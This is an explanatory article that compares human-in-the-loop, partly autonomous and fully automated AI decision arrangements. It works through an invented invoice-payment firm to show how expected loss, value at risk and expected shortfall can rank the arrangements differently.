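# Human-in-the-loop versus autonomous AI decisions: comparing expected and worst-case risk

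## Four ways to divide decisions between people and AI

In human-in-the-loop decision-making, an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes an action and a person must approve it before it takes effect. In autonomous decision-making, the AI system acts without waiting for a person. Organisations use both, often within the same process. The choice between them depends partly on risk, which includes both how much the organisation loses through mistakes on average and how much it could lose in a rare, very bad year. An arrangement that keeps average losses low can still leave the organisation exposed to a very large loss.

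People and AI can divide decisions in many ways, but four arrangements are enough to compare the risks. In a *human-only* arrangement, people decide and act without AI. In an *AI-assisted* arrangement, AI recommends actions and a person approves each one. In a *partly autonomous* arrangement, AI decides and acts on some cases and passes the rest to people. In a *fully automated* arrangement, AI decides and acts on every case without a person approving each one, although someone may still monitor the totals.

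### The steps of a decision

Each arrangement is a way of staffing a *decision pipeline*, which is all the steps from information to action for one kind of decision, together with the people or systems that perform and check them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides this work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a process may have no single level of automation. For example, a firm may use software to read every invoice but have a clerk make the payments.

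Comparing losses is easier if these functions are divided slightly differently. The first two can be combined as gathering information. The third is better split into recommending and deciding, because AI-assisted arrangements differ from more autonomous ones in whether the AI only recommends or also decides. The fourth is acting. Checking is an additional function, in which a person or system compares the decision with what it should have been, before or after it takes effect.

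When a firm handles a supplier's invoice, a clerk or a program reads it and finds the matching order and delivery note (gather), proposes to pay, hold or query it (recommend), chooses one of these options (decide) and releases the money (act). The check may be a second look before the money leaves, or a comparison of the bank statement with the orders a week later.

| Step | Human-only | AI-assisted | Partly autonomous | Fully automated |
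|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | People | AI | AI | AI |
| Recommend | People | AI | AI | AI |
| Decide | People | People, on every case | AI on some cases, people on the rest | AI |
| Act | People | People, or software once a person approves | AI on its own cases; people, or software on their approval, on the rest | AI |
| Check | Colleagues, auditors | The approver, then auditors | People on the cases they receive; review afterwards for the others | Software, and people who review results afterwards |

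An AI-assisted firm and a fully automated one may use identical software to produce recommendations. In that case, their risks differ only because of what happens next.

### In the loop and on the loop

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe the two main positions a person can hold in terms of cause and effect. A person *in the loop* must contribute for the process to produce a decision. A person *on the loop* can prevent or change decisions that the process produces by default. One test is whether a firm's payments would stop if the person went home at noon. If they would, the person is in the loop; if not, the person is at most on the loop.

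A seemingly small design detail can determine whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. Suppose an AI prepares a batch of payments every afternoon. If the batch waits for a manager's signature, the manager is in the loop. If it goes out at five o'clock unless the manager objects, the manager is on the loop, even though the person and the screen are the same. These two designs are one step apart on a well-known scale of automation levels, but Baum and Laux argue that the scale hides a difference in kind between them. They seem to be right where risk is concerned, because if the manager is absent, the first design delays the payments and the second sends them.

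Supervision on the loop also varies in when the person can step in. Baum and Laux separate live monitoring, where someone can still stop the payment in question, from periodic review, which can only improve later payments. A weekly audit doesn't recover money by itself, but it can shorten the *detection time*, meaning how long a fault runs before someone notices and stops it. Baum and Laux also include limits that a person sets in advance and revises with experience as a form of supervision on the loop. One example is an *authority limit*, a cap enforced by the system on what a person or an AI can do alone, which works even when nobody is watching. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. People in this position learn of individual harm late.

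In these terms, an AI-assisted arrangement has a gate on every case. A partly autonomous one has a gate on the cases that reach people and at most a switch on the rest. A fully automated one has at most a switch on any case.

Some people use these terms differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm as "in the loop", including some people whom others would place on the loop. According to a report on the legal site Mondaq, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used "human in command" at a London conference in September 2026 to mean that an AI takes no binding action without sign-off, and "human in the loop" to mean that a person can redirect the AI while it works. A buyer who hears that a product "keeps a human in the loop" therefore learns little, and it would help to ask what happens when that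 human does nothing.

Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described approval by a person as today's default, and many expected a move towards supervision as confidence grows. Shah similarly expected most live uses to have a person signing off or taking part in the decision over the next six to twelve months, with more of the repeatable work under supervision within two to three years. These are expectations, but *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) provides a count for coding. It examined a public collection of the repeating routines that people write for AI agents (programs that use an AI model to take actions as well as produce text). Human approval appeared in 36% of the routines, mostly where an action was destructive, financial or external, or touched a live system. Approving the dangerous steps and letting the rest run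 is the partly autonomous arrangement, though coding routines are a poor guide to accounts departments.

### Why a job title does not settle it

A decision is AI-assisted in a useful sense only if the person approving it actually reviews it, so employing a "payments approver" is not enough. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft of a standard for AI agents at banks, propose five tiers of autonomy. In one tier, a person approves every material action. In the next tier up, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. The draft would classify a system by its approval log rather than its settings. A system belongs in the lower tier if reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject the agent's proposals, and in the higher tier if they approve everything by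 reflex, even when the software requires their approval. Hsu and colleagues also suggest adding wrong but harmless proposals to the queue, and intercepting them afterwards, to measure how many the reviewers stop.

Reflexive acceptance is well documented. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Sometimes the approver never sees the case at all. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a design in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once, and later operations that match it go ahead without further approval. AWS recommends tying each such grant to a specific command or resource and excluding high-risk operations. A firm that ignored this advice could truthfully report that a person had approved every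 payment to a supplier, even if that person had given a single approval months earlier and never seen the later payments.

The same problem arises in British data protection law, which requires extra safeguards when a significant decision about someone is "solely automated". According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, a human decision-maker must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. A decision that a person merely rubber-stamps still counts as solely automated. The ICO examined automated recruitment at more than 30 employers and reported in March 2026 that they often relied solely on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

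Baum and Laux would classify the rubber-stamper differently from Hsu and colleagues. On their definitions, someone who must click "approve" is in the loop, however thoughtless the click, but that alone does not make them an overseer. The disagreement is mostly about labels, and it goes away if one separates where a check sits in the decision process from how much it stops. An arrangement's name can show where the check sits, but measuring how much it stops requires a *catch rate*, the share of wrong decisions that the check stops before they take effect.

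A title can also mislead because one person may hold different positions towards different decisions. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. Similarly, a clerk might have to approve every new supplier's bank details but have no part in the payments that follow. That firm has a human in the loop when it approves bank details, but not when it makes payments.

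### What counts as a loss

Before comparing arrangements, a firm has to decide what to count. Financial losses are the simplest, and include payments to the wrong party, the cost of correcting mistakes, and fines. Some decisions, such as those in surgery or driving, can also injure people. There is no generally accepted way to convert injuries into dollars, so a firm may do better to report them separately than to include them in a total.

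Wrongful refusals are easy to miss because they leave little trace in the accounts. Crootof and colleagues imagine a company whose software screens résumés and video interviews and, without human review, rejects applicants who fall short. If it rejects a capable applicant, that person misses out on a job, and the company may never learn of the mistake. Card fraud software makes the same kind of mistake when it declines an honest customer's purchase, though the customer is more likely to complain.

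Delay also matters, especially in the arrangements that involve people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates approval of each decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest. Some decisions can't wait for a person. Hsu and colleagues give card payments as an example of full automation, because the system must approve or decline them within milliseconds. A fair comparison therefore counts both the errors that human review prevents and the time it takes.

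Decisions can also harm outsiders. An unpaid supplier may miss its own payroll, and Mitchell and colleagues list cases where the damage falls well beyond the person using the agent, such as private data made public. The draft by Hsu and colleagues has fields for the cost of failure, including business impact and penalties, and separate fields for the effect on customers and markets and the range of people the system can affect. It also grades actions by whether anyone can undo them, and releasing a payment ranks as irreversible. How much autonomy an AI has is a poor measure of risk until one knows what it can do. On reversibility alone, Hsu and colleagues judge an unsupervised agent that only reads data to be less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

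### An invented example: paying invoices

This example uses an invented firm and invented figures. The firm pays 100,000 invoices a year, averaging $5,000 each. Over 250 working days, that comes to 400 invoices and $2 million a day. Loss here means only the firm's own money and excludes any harm to suppliers.

Two kinds of mistake matter. A *routine error*, such as a misread digit, occurs in one case independently of the others and costs $500 to correct. A *systematic fault*, which engineers call a common-cause failure, is a single cause that makes many decisions wrong until someone stops it. In the human-only firm, this might be a fraudster who convinces a clerk that suppliers have changed banks. In the other firms, it might be a software update that makes the AI take account numbers from the wrong field. Every arrangement has a 2% chance of such a fault each year, and a year with one is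 called a *bad year*.

| Invented inputs | Human-only | AI-assisted | Partly autonomous | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine errors, share of invoices | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cost of each routine error | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Processing cost per invoice | $6.00 | $4.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Yearly chance of a systematic fault | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Invoices the fault affects per day | 40 | 400 | 360 | 400 |
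| Average value of those invoices | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Detection time, working days | 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss if the fault occurs | $1 million | $2 million | $7.2 million | $20 million |

The last row is the product of the three rows above it, on the pessimistic assumption that the firm loses every affected payment in full.

In the human-only firm, ten clerks share the work, so each handles 40 invoices a day. The fraudster deceives one of them for five days, and the firm loses 40 invoices × $5,000 × 5 days = $1 million. The other nine clerks keep paying the right accounts.

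In the AI-assisted firm, a single system prepares all 400 invoices, so the fault affects every payment at once. But people review each one and somebody notices the fault by the end of the first day, so the loss is 400 × $5,000 × 1 day = $2 million. This figure depends heavily on the approvers paying attention. If they approved payments without checking them for ten days before anyone noticed, the loss would be $20 million, the same as with no approvers.

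The partly autonomous firm lets the AI pay 360 small invoices a day, averaging $2,000, and sends the other 40 to people. Nobody checks the small payments individually, so the fault runs for ten working days, perhaps until suppliers start to ask where their money is. It affects 360 × $2,000 × 10 = $7.2 million in payments. The example assumes that the fault does not affect the 40 invoices that people handle. Since the day's invoices total $2 million, those 40 average $32,000 each and make up 64% of the money, though they are only a tenth of the invoices.

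With full automation, the fault also lasts ten days but affects the large invoices too: 400 × $5,000 × 10 = $20 million.

Giving all four arrangements the same 2% chance is a simplification. A real firm would have no reason to expect a deceived clerk and a faulty software update to be equally likely, and the true chance could be higher or lower for any of the four. Equal chances make the example easier to follow because the differences between the arrangements in a bad year then depend only on how many payments the fault affects, how large they are and how long it lasts.

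## Expected loss and how to calculate it

Expected loss is the average loss over a stated period, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. In the invoice firm's human-only arrangement, 2% of invoices contain a routine error that costs $500 to correct, so the expected loss per invoice is 0.02 × $500 = $10. Each invoice results in a loss of either $500 or nothing, and $10 is the average over many invoices. For 100,000 invoices a year, the expected loss is $1 million.

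For a systematic fault, the firm multiplies the yearly chance by the loss it would cause, which in the human-only arrangement is 0.02 × $1 million = $20,000. Adding the two parts gives an expected loss of $1.02 million a year:

Expected yearly loss = (decisions × error rate × cost per error) + (yearly chance of a fault × loss if it occurs)

Averages can be added like this even when the events are related, as Srivastava (2026) notes in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The total is correct only if no loss is counted twice, and the invoice example counts a few twice. In a bad year under full automation, the fault affects 4,000 invoices, about 32 of which would also contain a routine error. Counting these twice adds at most $16,000 to the loss in that year, or $320 a year on average, which is small enough to ignore.

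Banks calculate the expected loss on loans in much the same way. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines a loan's expected loss over one year as the probability that the borrower defaults, times the amount owed at default, times the share of that amount the bank fails to recover. A hypothetical $100,000 loan with a 1% chance of default and a 40% loss after default has an expected loss of $400. The committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, describes expected losses as a cost of doing business that banks cover through their pricing and by setting money aside. Banks hold capital to cover losses above the expected level, which do not occur every year but can be very large.

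### From a failure to a harm

The invoice formula uses a single error rate, whatever mix of mistakes and checks produced it. To see what a human check contributes, one has to separate the mistakes a system makes from the mistakes that take effect. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, do this by writing the expected loss from one decision as three factors:

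Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by misjudging a borrower. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure turns into harm when the system runs at automation level A, which is scored from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity, or size of the loss, when harm occurs.

If a decision that does no harm causes no loss, the expected loss is the probability of harm times the average severity. If harm can only follow from a failure, the probability of harm is the probability of a failure times the probability that a failure leads to harm. Srivastava and Sah show that this second probability equals the share of wrong outputs that a person or system carries out, as long as every wrong output that is carried out does harm. Under that condition, it is one minus the catch rate. A firm can influence this probability directly, with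 approval steps, faster detection or an off switch, without changing the AI model.

Their example is a lender that uses AI to assess 1,000 credit applications a month. They call the example stylised, and all its inputs are assumptions.

| Credit example, per month | High automation | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures, at 3% | 30 | 30 |
| Share of failures that become harm | 85% | 15% |
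| Harms | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Average severity | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

Review lowers the expected loss by $1,050,000 a month, or 82%. Srivastava and Sah suppose the review costs $100,000 a month in extra staff and slower processing, which leaves a net gain of $950,000.

This calculation doesn't use the automation score. Srivastava and Sah define it as the highest of three scores: who decides, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly anyone detects a failure. A system that decides alone scores 1 for who decides, and one that needs a person's approval scores 0.5, so their overall scores must be at least 1 and 0.5. But Srivastava and Sah give the fully automated lender 0.9 and the lender with human approval 0.1. This doesn't affect the results, because they chose the 85% and 15% directly, but the example doesn't show how to derive a probability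 of harm from a level of automation.

### What the credit example takes for granted

Both lenders lose $50,000 per harm, so review can change only the number of harms. With severity held constant, the formula cannot show that one arrangement has a larger worst case than another. An expected loss of $225,000 a month could come from four or five harms of $50,000 each, or from a 1% chance of losing $22.5 million at once. Srivastava and Sah list whether severity varies with automation as an open question, and they note that an AI agent's failures may compound over several actions before anyone detects them. But their formulas for how risk changes with automation keep severity fixed.

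In the invoice example, if an analyst used the average loss from a systematic fault, $7.55 million, for all four arrangements, the fault would add $151,000 a year to each one's expected loss. Full automation would then appear to have the lowest expected loss, at about $0.55 million, although it has the second highest with the correct severities.

Severity can also rise when a control works well. In *R-BED*, which appeared nine months after the paper with Sah, Srivastava lets every factor depend on the system as configured, including its permissions and controls. In one invented example, an AI agent fails in 4% of sessions, and 80% of those failures cause harm averaging 60 currency units, so the expected loss is 1.92 units a session. Adding an independent limit check cuts the share of failures that cause harm to 1% but raises the average harm to 70 units, because the harms that still get through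 are larger. The expected loss nevertheless falls to 0.028 units a session. In lending, the Basel Committee warns that long-run average severity can understate losses in a downturn, when collateral may lose value, and it asks banks to use downturn figures where losses would be higher.

The credit example also assumes that the AI fails 3% of the time however much the lender automates. Srivastava and Sah think this is plausible where one team builds the model and another deploys it, but they give reasons why it might not hold. A firm may test a system more thoroughly if it plans to let the system act alone, which would lower the failure rate. A highly automated system may also handle more decisions and so run into more unusual cases. The assumption also makes it hard to compare a human-only arrangement, because people working without AI make mistakes at their own rate, as the clerks in the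 invoice example do.

The 85% catch rate is also an assumption, and it depends on which loans are reviewed as well as how attentive the reviewers are. The example requires review only for approvals above $10,000, so smaller loans go through unchecked. If a tenth of the failures were in those smaller loans, reviewers would have to catch about 94% of the rest to stop 85% overall. Review could pay for itself at a lower catch rate, though. At $50,000 per harm, preventing two harms a month covers the $100,000 cost. Under high automation, 15% of failures already do no harm, so review would break even if it raised that share to about 22%.

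A more doubtful assumption is that reviewers remove errors and never add any. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic underwriting in a randomised experiment in car lending. Across 140,000 applications, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which are the cases a firm would be most inclined to send to a person. The experiment did not test people reviewing an algorithm's decisions, so it gives no catch rate, but it does make it hard to assume that adding human judgement can only help.

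In theory, a reviewer might make decisions worse by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who do this because they treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, when the two overlap. In the model, once the AI is accurate enough, it has a lower expected loss alone than with the person. If the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person working alone. A person who combined the information correctly would always improve on the AI alone. The model does not show how often real reviewers double-count evidence. In the invoice example, the routine error rate is 1.2% with approvers and 0.8% without them, as would happen if approvers introduced more small mistakes than they removed.

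### One loss is not an average

Srivastava and Sah also apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They set the $440 million equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where 0.9 is the probability that a failure becomes harm and $500 million is their estimate of the most the firm could have lost. Solving for P(F) gives a failure probability of about 98% each time the firm deployed software.

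This is a mistake. The formula gives an average over all the deployments that could have failed, including the many that would have gone well, but $440 million is the loss from one that did fail. One failure does not show that failure was almost certain. If the true probability of failure had been 1%, the expected loss per deployment would have been $4.5 million, and the actual loss could still have been $440 million. The same error affects the estimate that stronger oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, which also uses the 98%. At a failure probability of 1%, the same calculation gives $750,000.

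The paper reports no empirical validation. Srivastava and Sah say that a credible test would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, as well as counts of the deployments that had no incident. Srivastava also says that nobody has empirically validated *R-BED*. The decomposition follows from its definitions and assumptions, so it does not need empirical validation, but a firm does need evidence for each number it puts into it. The credit example gives no evidence for its numbers.

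### Labour, delay and wrongful refusals

An arrangement with a low expected loss may still be expensive to run, so Srivastava and Sah define total cost as the direct cost of automation, plus the cost of human oversight, plus expected loss. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) compares production costs, and counts full automation as feasible if an AI system that performs at the required level costs no more than having people do the whole task. Partial automation can be feasible with a less accurate system if the system and the people working with it together cost no more than people alone. A firm may therefore spend less by continuing to pay people for the difficult part of a task than by paying for the last improvements in accuracy.

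If each day of waiting costs the same, the expected loss from delay is the number of decisions multiplied by the average wait and the cost per day. Often the daily cost varies. An invoice can wait harmlessly until its due date and then incur a late fee, so the firm should count how many payments miss the date.

Wrongful refusals need their own term because the decomposition covers only failures that get through. The idea of counting them is older than the current debate about AI. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by the expected value of each, counting misses and false alarms along with their costs. For a check on decisions, that gives:

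Expected loss = (chance of a wrong decision × chance the check misses it × cost of a miss) + (chance of a correct decision × chance the check blocks it × cost of blocking it)

In the credit example, suppose that reviewers turned away 50 good applicants a month, each of whom would have brought the lender $3,000 in profit. The lender would lose $150,000 a month, more than it spends on review. Review would still pay for itself if each harm cost $50,000. At $5,000 per harm, however, the 21 harms prevented would be worth $105,000, which would barely cover the $100,000 spent on review and would not also cover the lost profit.

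The reviewers in the credit example see only approvals, so they also miss applicants whom the AI wrongly rejects. If the lender sets too strict a cutoff, the system will reject creditworthy people without any technical failure. Srivastava and Sah's derivation excludes such losses because it assumes that harm requires a failure. Srivastava later added separate calculations, with no failure factor, for these losses and for harm from deliberate misuse.

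### The invoice firm's average year

The table applies the formula to all four arrangements, using the invented inputs from the first section. It has no separate line for delay.

| Invented example, per year | Human-only | AI-assisted | Partly autonomous | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Systematic fault, 2% of its loss | $20,000 | $40,000 | $144,000 | $400,000 |
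| **Expected loss** | **$1,020,000** | **$640,000** | **$644,000** | **$800,000** |
| Processing | $600,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| **Expected loss plus processing** | **$1,620,000** | **$1,040,000** | **$794,000** | **$850,000** |
| Cost in a year without a fault | $1,600,000 | $1,000,000 | $650,000 | $450,000 |

The AI-assisted arrangement has the lowest expected loss, but only by $4,000 a year over the partly autonomous one. People approve 90,000 more invoices in the AI-assisted firm, so a delay that cost five cents on each of those would reverse the order. Once the firm includes processing costs, the partly autonomous arrangement is the cheapest on average, full automation costs $56,000 more, and the AI-assisted arrangement costs $246,000 more.

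Routine errors, which occur about three times every working day, contribute $400,000 to full automation's expected loss. A fault that occurs on average once in 50 years contributes the other $400,000. The total does not distinguish between these two sources.

The ranking also depends on the 2% chance of a fault, the input a real firm would know least about. If the chance were below about 1.6% in every arrangement, full automation would be cheapest on average, and if it were above about 6.7%, the AI-assisted arrangement would be cheapest.

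In 98 years out of 100 there is no fault, and full automation costs the least, at about $450,000, compared with $650,000 for the partly autonomous arrangement, $1 million for the AI-assisted one and $1.6 million for people alone. If the chance of a fault is independent from year to year, a firm that automates fully has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. During those ten years it would spend about $200,000 a year less than it would with the partly autonomous arrangement, even though that arrangement has the lower average cost. Full automation costs an average of $850,000 a year, but no single year costs close to that, because the firm spends about $450,000 in a year without a fault and $20.45 million in a year with one.

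## What "worst case" can mean

An average can fail to describe either an ordinary year or a bad one, so a cautious firm will also ask for the worst case. People use that phrase for at least five quantities: the maximum possible loss, the worst credible scenario, the probability of ruin, value at risk and expected shortfall. These quantities do not all rank the four arrangements in the same order. Value at risk and expected shortfall can even put full automation at opposite ends of the ranking when calculated from the same losses.

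### Maximum loss, credible scenarios and ruin

The *maximum possible loss* is the most a firm could lose if everything went wrong. The invoice firm could lose the whole $500 million it pays out in a year by sending every payment to the wrong account. All four arrangements pay the same invoices, so they have the same maximum possible loss and can't be ranked by it. The measure would help distinguish them if one had a lower enforced limit, such as a cap on the total an AI is authorized to pay out.

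The *worst credible scenario* is the most damaging event the assessors consider plausible enough to plan for. In the invoice example, this is a bad year, in which the loss is the cost of the fault plus the year's routine errors, excluding processing costs. That loss is $2.0 million for the human-only arrangement, $2.6 million for the AI-assisted one, $7.7 million for the partly autonomous one and $20.4 million for full automation.

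A scenario is easy to explain and challenge because its assumptions are visible. But it has no probability attached, and it depends on what the assessors find believable. For example, the AI-assisted firm's $2.6 million becomes $20.6 million if the assessors expect its approvers to miss the fault for ten days.

The *probability of ruin* is the chance that losses over a stated period exceed what the organisation can absorb. It depends on the organisation's finances as well as on how it makes decisions. Suppose the invoice firm could survive a loss of up to $10 million in any one year. Only full automation could then ruin it, with a chance of 2% a year, or 18% over ten years if faults are independent from year to year. If the firm could survive only $5 million, the partly autonomous arrangement would also have a 2% chance of ruining it each year. The two arrangements would then be equally dangerous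 by this measure, although losses would exceed the limit by $2.7 million under partial autonomy and by $15.4 million under full automation. That difference would matter to the bankrupt firm's creditors, though perhaps not to its owners.

### Value at risk

*Value at risk* is the loss that a firm does not exceed in a stated share of periods. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it as the lowest amount that the loss will stay within with a given probability. If L is the loss over the period and β is that probability, called the confidence level, then:

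VaR(β) = the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ β

The usual confidence levels are 90%, 95% and 99%. Some writers give the share of bad cases instead, so a "5% value at risk" and a "95% value at risk" are normally the same figure.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe value at risk as the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases. It marks where the worst cases begin but doesn't measure how bad they get. Two firms can have the same value at risk even if one could lose a hundred times as much beyond that point.

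### Expected shortfall

*Expected shortfall*, which Rockafellar and Uryasev call conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst cases. When the distribution of losses is continuous, it equals the average of all losses at or above the value at risk.

The invoice example is less simple because a year under full automation costs either $0.4 million or $20.4 million. No cut-off isolates exactly the worst 5% of years, so averaging the losses beyond a cut-off doesn't give the average for that 5%. Losses above $0.4 million occur in only 2% of years and average $20.4 million. Losses of $0.4 million or more occur in every year, so their average is the ordinary expected loss of $0.8 million.

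Acerbi and Tasche give a definition that works in both situations. It takes every loss above the value at risk, then adds just enough of the losses equal to it to make up the required share. Written in terms of losses, it is:

ES(β) = [E(L; L > VaR) + VaR × (1 − β − P(L > VaR))] ÷ (1 − β)

The term E(L; L > VaR) is the sum of all losses above the value at risk, each multiplied by its probability. Under full automation, the worst 5% of years are the 2% with a fault and another 3% without one, so the 95% expected shortfall is (0.02 × $20.4 million + 0.03 × $0.4 million) ÷ 0.05 = $8.4 million.

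Rockafellar and Uryasev found another way to calculate expected shortfall, which does not require knowing the value at risk beforehand:

ES(β) = the minimum, over all amounts a, of a + E[max(L − a, 0)] ÷ (1 − β)

One can think of *a* as money set aside. The second term is the average amount by which losses exceed it, multiplied by 20 at the 95% level. If the fully automated firm sets aside $0.4 million, it has a 2% chance of a $20 million overrun, so the average overrun is $0.4 million. Multiplying that average by 20 and adding the money set aside gives $8.4 million. Setting aside nothing gives $16 million, and setting aside $20.4 million gives $20.4 million. The value at risk is the amount set aside that minimizes this total, or the lowest such amount if there are several.

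The 1999 paper assumed loss distributions without jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the measure to distributions with jumps, which are common in practice because many models use a limited set of scenarios. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proved that the minimum always equals the value given by its own definition of expected shortfall.

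### How the ranking reverses

The table applies all five measures to the invoice firm. The last row uses the supposed limit of $10 million.

| Invented example, one year | Human-only | AI-assisted | Partly autonomous | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum possible loss | $500m | $500m | $500m | $500m |
| Value at risk, 95% | $1.0m | $0.6m | $0.5m | $0.4m |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | $1.4m | $1.4m | $3.38m | $8.4m |
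| Loss in a bad year | $2.0m | $2.6m | $7.7m | $20.4m |
| Chance of losing more than $10m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Full automation looks like the safest arrangement when measured by value at risk, and by far the most dangerous when measured by expected shortfall. If the fault occurs exactly as often as its probability implies, 100 years will include 98 ordinary years and two bad ones. Ranking those years from the smallest loss to the largest shows why the two measures disagree.

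Value at risk at 95% is the loss in the 95th year of this line. That year is ordinary under every arrangement, so the figure includes only losses from routine errors. Full automation makes the fewest routine errors and therefore has the lowest value at risk. The two bad years are at positions 99 and 100, so the size of their losses does not affect the figure. It would still be $0.4 million if the fault cost $200 million instead of $20 million.

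Expected shortfall at 95% averages the last five years in the line, which are three ordinary years and the two bad ones. For full automation, that is (3 × $0.4 million + 2 × $20.4 million) ÷ 5 = $8.4 million. For the human-only arrangement, it is (3 × $1.0 million + 2 × $2.0 million) ÷ 5 = $1.4 million. Full automation saves $0.6 million on routine errors in each of the five years, but in the two bad years its fault costs $19 million more.

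Two of the five years are bad, so expected shortfall at 95% equals the expected loss of a firm with a 40% chance of a fault instead of 2%. The AI-assisted and human-only firms tie at $1.4 million because the AI-assisted firm spends $0.4 million less on routine errors, but a fault costs it $1 million more, which adds $0.4 million to its expected loss at a 40% chance.

These figures use the same cost for routine errors every year. If errors are independent, the yearly cost would typically vary by $14,000 to $22,000 in either direction, depending on the arrangement. This variation is too small to change any of the rankings, though it would break the tie.

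### The period and the confidence level

A statement such as "our value at risk is $0.4 million" is incomplete, because both measures require a period and a confidence level. Changing either can change which arrangement looks safest.

| Invented example | Human-only | AI-assisted | Partly autonomous | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, one year, 99% | $2.0m | $2.6m | $7.7m | $20.4m |
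| Value at risk, ten years, 95% | $11.0m | $8.0m | $12.2m | $24.0m |
| Expected shortfall, one year, 90% | $1.2m | $1.0m | $1.94m | $4.4m |
| Expected shortfall, one year, 99% | $2.0m | $2.6m | $7.7m | $20.4m |

Full automation ranks first by value at risk at a 95% confidence level, but last at 99%. The whole change happens at 98%, because the fault has a 2% chance. Full automation's value at risk is $0.4 million at 98% and $20.4 million at 98.1%. As Acerbi and Tasche showed, expected shortfall has no such jumps. For full automation, it rises gradually with the confidence level to $20.4 million at 98% and then stays there.

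Which arrangement has the lowest expected shortfall still depends on the level. The AI-assisted arrangement has the lowest at 90%, the AI-assisted and human-only arrangements tie for the lowest at 95%, and the human-only arrangement has the lowest at 99%. Full automation has the highest at all three levels.

Measuring over a longer period can also make value at risk include the fault. Over ten years, the chance of at least one fault is 18% and the chance of two or more is under 2%, so value at risk at 95% includes the cost of one fault. Full automation then has a value at risk of $24 million, made up of ten years of routine errors and one fault. Over a single month, the chance of a fault is about 0.17%, so even a 99% value at risk leaves it out. A firm that calculated its risk every month could therefore report a small, steady figure for years while exposed to a $20 million loss.

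### What a sound measure must satisfy

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure "coherent" if it has all of them. In the form that Acerbi and Tasche use, they are:

- If an activity can never lose money, its risk is zero or less.
- The risk of two activities together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
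- Multiplying every outcome by the same positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Adding a certain sum of money to an activity reduces its risk by that sum.

Expected shortfall has all four properties, but value at risk lacks the one about combining activities. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds, and it can also happen with two businesses. Suppose each business has a 4% chance of losing $10 million in a year and otherwise loses nothing, and that they never both lose money in the same year. Each business alone has no loss in 96% of years, so its value at risk at the 95% level is zero. Together they have an 8% chance of losing $10 million, so their combined value at risk is $10 million.

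Pooling the businesses added no losses, but it raised the chance of a loss from below 5% to above 5%. Expected shortfall is $8 million for each business and $10 million for the two together, well below the $16 million sum of the separate figures. Assuming the losses never coincide only simplifies the arithmetic, since the combined value at risk would still be $10 million if they were independent.

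This can mislead a company that assesses its automated systems one at a time. Suppose a group has three subsidiaries that each pay invoices the way the fully automated firm does, and their faults are independent. Each reports a value at risk of $0.4 million at 95%, so head office might add these up and get $1.2 million. But the chance that at least one subsidiary has a fault is 5.9%, so the group's actual value at risk is $21.2 million. Adding up the three expected shortfalls would give $25.2 million, compared with about $21.7 million for the group. This sum errs on the side of caution, as it always will for a measure with the second property.

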